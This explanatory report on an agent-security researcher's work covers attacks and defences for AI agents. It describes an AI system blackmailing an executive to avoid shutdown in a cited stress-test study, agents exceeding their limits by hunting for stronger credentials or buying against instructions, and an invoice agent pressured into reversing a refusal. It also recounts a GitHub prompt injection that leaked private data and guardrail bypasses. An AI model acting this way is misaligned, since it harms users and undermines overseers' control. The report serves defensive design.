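The check has to be in the part of the system that approves the payment. If it is a separate tool that the agent may choose to use, a user can try to persuade the agent to skip it. The check should also read the amount from the stored invoice. Otherwise the model might pass $20,000 to the check and then approve $21,000. A company that accepts several currencies would need to convert amounts to one currency before checking them.

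Even a well-placed check would miss some simple tricks, such as a supplier splitting the $21,000 bill into two invoices of $10,500. The company could have a person review any supplier's invoices that total more than $20,000 in a month. That would catch the split bill, but it would also delay honest suppliers who do a lot of work, and a dishonest one might evade the review by registering under a second name.

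The check also cannot verify that an invoice is genuine. A $19,000 bill for work nobody did is below the limit. To catch it, the company has to compare the invoice with an order and confirm that someone received the goods or services. An agent could help gather those records, but a person or a fixed rule should determine what happens when they don't match.

### Howe's other remedies

Howe recommended fixed rules where possible, including validators, which reject data that breaks a set condition. She also suggested moving some of the agent's work into a workflow, in which the developer decides the order of the steps. For the invoice agent, the program could always check the amount and the supplier before calling the model. Removing the speed goal from the instructions might also help, because it would take away the argument that worked in her demonstration, though a user could look for another.

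Her other remedies would make an attack harder or easier to notice:

- Logs and alerts could show that the agent had reversed a refusal. They would help most if the company waited before paying, because otherwise the money might be gone before anyone read the alert.
- Guardrails could look for a user who keeps pressing after a refusal or asks about the agent's instructions. They might also stop an honest supplier who was disputing a mistake.
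- Red teaming, including tests with different models, could find weaknesses before release. Passing such a test would not guarantee that the limit held the next time.
- Limits on tokens, the units of text a model processes, and on retries could restrict how long an agent keeps working on a request.

Howe also told developers to learn how their framework handles memory and context. Doing so could have prevented the second approval. If the agent had started each invoice with an empty conversation, it would have had no record of the first approval when Howe mentioned it. But she could still have tried the pressure that worked on the first invoice, so the company would also need the fixed limit.

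Three of her examples, for logging, validation and running code safely, came from Pydantic, which had supported the New York hackathon. The advice does not depend on Pydantic's products, since a developer can implement the $20,000 check in a line or two of ordinary code.

Howe published the agent's code, and at least one team has built on it. At a later hackathon in San Francisco, two people set out to make the agent show users only their own invoices and accept only amounts below $20,000. AI Tinkerers' *kevin malone* describes their plan but gives no test results. They wanted to check the user's intent and the state of the conversation, and to have the agent update its rules as it learned from mistakes. Updating the rules this way is risky for this agent, because a user who could influence the new rules would have another way to poison its memory.

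## The Insecure Agents podcast and the move to Keycard

Howe and Kyle Bhiro started *Insecure Agents* in early 2025, around the time of the New York hackathon. Bhiro returned as a guest in April 2026, by then representing Pensar, one of the two companies that scanned code at the hackathon. Livingstone's June announcement names only Howe as host.

The show brought together people who build agents and people who secure them. Guests included Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. Howe released episodes faster as the show went on. Trail of Bits' *Insecure Agents 18* (2025) dates the eighteenth episode to December 2025, and Audible lists the thirty-second on May 7, 2026. Three of the episodes in between came out on one day in April, all from RSAC, a large security conference.

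The size of the podcast's audience is hard to tell. The podcast database Rephonic lists *Insecure Agents* at 95th in Apple's US chart for technology news but shows only seven listener ratings. Live events are a better sign of interest. According to Livingstone, "Building Internal AI" drew more than 100 people to hear speakers from Sentry, Browserbase, Cloudflare and Keycard. Keycard was therefore taking part in the podcast's events before it became the sponsor.

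### Two episodes

One guest was Aengus Lynch, a machine-learning researcher who had been an Anthropic contractor. They discussed a June 2025 study that stress-tested 16 leading models for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something its operators do not want. In one test, Claude read an executive's email, found evidence of an affair and used it to blackmail the executive, who was about to shut it down.

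When Howe later wrote about the episode, she treated the case mainly as a problem of access. The agent could both read the inbox and send email. She suggested letting it only read, or having a person approve each message. Either restriction would have blocked a threat by email without changing what the model was inclined to do, so an agent with another way to reach the executive could still have made the threat. Howe also counted the case among "real agent exploits", although the researchers had made up the company and the executive.

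The June 15, 2026 episode covered the US government's June 12 order that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

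Two days later, more than 100 security experts, some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. Ortutay (2026) reported on the letter for the Associated Press in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*. Howe's guests, Stamos and Andrew Becherer, CISO at the security company Socket, had both signed it. The question in the episode's title was whether the order set a dangerous precedent. Howe had no guest to defend the order, so the episode is a better guide to the signatories' case than to the government's. The published description doesn't give Howe's view, though its wording leans towards her guests'.

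The letter's signatories weakened their argument by saying both that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws and that it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools away. If other models were nearly as good, the order protected very little, but defenders didn't lose much either. The objection to the process is stronger, since Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department soon lifted the controls and that access began to return on July 1.

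### Exploits and architecture

Howe made her fullest argument about access in an article for AI Cyber's *Winter 2026 Issue*. She described several exploits that a review of the agent's architecture might have prevented. By architecture she meant what an agent is connected to, where its model runs and how narrowly the developer has limited it to its task. The magazine's introduction makes a stronger claim than Howe did, saying that such reviews "would have" prevented the exploits.

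One of her cases, from May 2025, involved GitHub, where developers store and share code. An agent using GitHub's connector, which gives agents access to the service, read a public issue (a post for reporting bugs) that contained planted instructions. The agent followed them and copied data from the author's private projects onto a public page.

The design fault was that one agent could read text from strangers, open private projects and publish. Howe proposed cleaning the incoming text, putting a permission boundary around private data, and using separate models for the untrusted text and the private data. The permission boundary is probably the most dependable of these. If the agent can access only the public project while it works on that project's issues, GitHub will block it from reading anything private, whatever instructions an issue contains. Cleaning the text is less reliable, because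 an instruction in plain English can look much like the rest of a bug report. The permission boundary has a limit, though, because a developer who wants the agent to compare public and private code has to give it access to both, which brings back the risk.

Howe borrowed a distinction between soft and hard boundaries from Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity. Soft boundaries depend on a model behaving well, while hard boundaries depend on ordinary software that gives the same result every time. She classed guardrails that use language models as soft and noted that Zenity had quickly bypassed the ones in an OpenAI product for building agents. Her hard boundaries included short-term credentials and a rule that one tool's output may not trigger another tool.

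In mid-2025 Howe recommended that a startup with money for only one thing spend it on guardrails. By the winter she was writing that "you can't slap on an LLM guardrail" and expect a secure product. She still wanted both kinds of boundary, but she now put the design first. She also had a commercial interest in design, since she was building a product to make architecture reviews faster and more consistent. It is unclear whether she finished it before she joined Keycard.

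In the same article Howe wrote that she had helped write OWASP's Top 10 for agents, though she did not specify which parts.

### The job at Keycard

Livingstone, Keycard's chief executive, announced on June 3, 2026 that the company would sponsor the podcast's growth and that Howe would join Keycard to keep building the show, its events and its community. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI boom continues with funding for Keycard, protocols for payment giants* describes Keycard's product as a platform that identifies agents, lets customers grant permissions by task, enforces those permissions and tracks what the agents do.

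Sources differ on Howe's job at Keycard. AI Engineer calls her an AI security engineer, while AI Council puts her on the go-to-market team, which finds and wins customers. Livingstone's description fits AI Council's better, as he mentioned the podcast and events but no engineering work. Both could be true, since startups that sell to developers often want engineers to do their public speaking. Howe may have supplied either biography, but neither quotes her on her work at Keycard.

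Growth Cyber's status is also uncertain. In late August 2026, AI Engineer still described the consultancy in the present tense, with a warning that the affiliations it lists may not be current. Its profile of Howe calls her the firm's founder but puts her work as a vCISO in the past. She may have closed the firm, paused it or kept a few clients, but there is no public announcement of any of these.

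### A permission for one task

Agent identity means credentials and permissions that show which agent is acting, for whom, and what it may do. Suppose Dana, an account manager, asks an agent to summarise one customer's contract before a meeting. In a typical design:

1. Dana signs in to the company's systems as usual and gives the agent the task.
2. The agent identifies itself with its own credential and asks the company's authorisation service for permission to read that contract for Dana.
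3. The service checks that Dana may read the contract and that the company allows this agent to do such work. It then issues a token, a digital pass that might last ten minutes and cover reading that one file.
4. The agent sends the token to the document store, which checks it and returns the contract.
5. The log records the agent, Dana, the file and the time.

If someone hid an instruction in the contract telling the agent to collect every other customer's contract, a guardrail would only make the attack less likely to succeed. But the token covers only one file, so the document store rejects requests for any other file, including those the agent makes by mistake.

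Many companies take a shortcut and let the agent use the employee's own login. The agent can then open everything Dana can, and the log shows only Dana's name. Another contributor to the winter issue of AI Cyber pointed out that the company then cannot prove whether a person or a machine made a change. Another common shortcut is a fixed key, which usually works until somebody cancels it. Keycard's co-founder Hanson (2025), in *How to Secure Agents using OAuth*, warned against pasting such keys into the settings of large numbers of agents.

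The token protects the other contracts only if the agent has no other way in. Howe raised this problem when she moderated a debate at the AI Engineer World's Fair about loops, programs that keep running a coding agent until it reaches a goal. She opened by asking whether there was a gap between the hype and what works in practice, according to Latent Space's *AIEWF Daily Dispatch*. *The Great Loops Debate* (Howe, Horthy and colleagues, 2026) shows that the discussion then turned to what stops a persistent agent from exceeding its permissions. Geoffrey Huntley, who popularised one such loop, described an agent that lacks the privileges to deploy a web service and searches the computer's files for a stronger credential. If Dana's company has left an administrator's key in a file the agent can read, the ten-minute token will offer little protection.

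This gets harder when an agent hands work on. Dana's agent might pass the contract to a second agent, which calls a translation service run by another company. Damian Schenkelman of Auth0, a company that sells identity software, discussed this on the podcast in June 2026. According to the episode description, the problem is knowing who is making the call and on whose behalf. One answer is for each token to list everyone in the chain, so the translation service can see both agents and Dana. Every system along the way has to check that list and pass it on.

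The debate also covered shared memory, which raises a similar question. If several agents save notes in one place, the company needs to know who wrote each note and who may read it. Livingstone, one of the debaters, called this an unsolved problem, even though his company sells access controls.

### Harm within the permission

An agent can also do damage with access it is meant to have. Dana's agent might misread the contract and give her the wrong renewal date, or hidden text in the contract could make it leave out an awkward clause. In both cases it would have read only the file it was allowed to read. If Dana had also let it email the customer, the agent could reveal the lowest price her company would accept. The log would record which agent sent the message and for whom, but the customer would already have read it.

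According to the summary of 1Password's *Agents need boundaries* (2026), a podcast episode with OpenAI's agent security lead, Fotis Chantzis, the hardest security problems arise after an agent gets access. 1Password sells tools for managing credentials, so it has an interest in the subject, but this claim makes its products look less complete.

In an everyday example from Fortune (2026), a person asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, yet none of them connects the charge to the instruction. A permission that covered only searching would have stopped the purchase. But the retailer would have to offer separate permissions for searching and buying, and somebody would have to translate the customer's instruction into the right permission.

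### Approval fatigue

Howe recommended having a person approve anything risky as a remedy for several of the exploits in her winter article, and she listed user approval as a hard boundary. She also warned of approval fatigue, in which people get tired or complacent and approve things they shouldn't. If Dana gets forty requests a day and nearly all are harmless, she will probably start approving them without reading them.

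Howe suggested considering approval by both a person and an AI. A second model would not get bored, and it might catch some of what Dana misses. But the second model is a soft boundary by Howe's own definition, and the text that misled the first model may mislead it too. Dana might also read requests even less carefully if she knew a model had already approved them.

Asking for approval less often seems more promising. Dana's agent could use its narrow permission to read the contract and ask her only before it sent an email or deleted something. In SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026), Corbridge, who develops an open-source security tool for agents, prioritized giving agents the fewest possible permissions and kept human approval for actions that nobody can undo. He said even that limited use of approval is contentious and doesn't scale. Narrow permissions can also bring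 the fatigue back if Dana has to approve every token, so the company should set rules in advance for routine tasks.

### Howe's interest in identity before Keycard

Keycard sells controls of this kind, so it matters whether Howe was arguing for them before the company paid her. In May 2025 she was not doing so prominently. The themes she picked out in her post for IriusRisk included monitoring agents as they run and having agents police other agents, but not identity.

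Howe was interested in agent identity before she took the job at Keycard. By the winter she was recommending short-term credentials and access that depends on context, though only as items in a longer list. The description of a podcast episode from before April 2026 opens with "The agent identity conversation is back", so the show had discussed the subject at least once before. The rest of the description, on Rephonic, mentions developers struggling to decide what an agent's memory should be able to access.

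It became much more prominent once she had the job. The podcast released an interview with Dick Hardt on the day of the announcement. Hardt created OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and was promoting a successor for agents called AAuth. The Auth0 episode followed five days later. Howe was also due to moderate a panel at an AAuth evening where Keycard's chief technology officer would speak. She moderated the loops debate, in which her own chief executive took part and one of the topics was how to show who an agent had acted for. Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* says that Keycard staff ask companies much the same question.

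Corbridge independently reached a similar view on narrow permissions, so the case for them doesn't depend on Keycard. Howe now has a stake, though, in whether companies need to buy a product to manage them. A business with hundreds of agents working for thousands of employees would struggle to issue and track ten-minute tokens without specialised software. But a startup with one agent and one database can get a good part of the protection from a read-only account, which it can set up in an afternoon.
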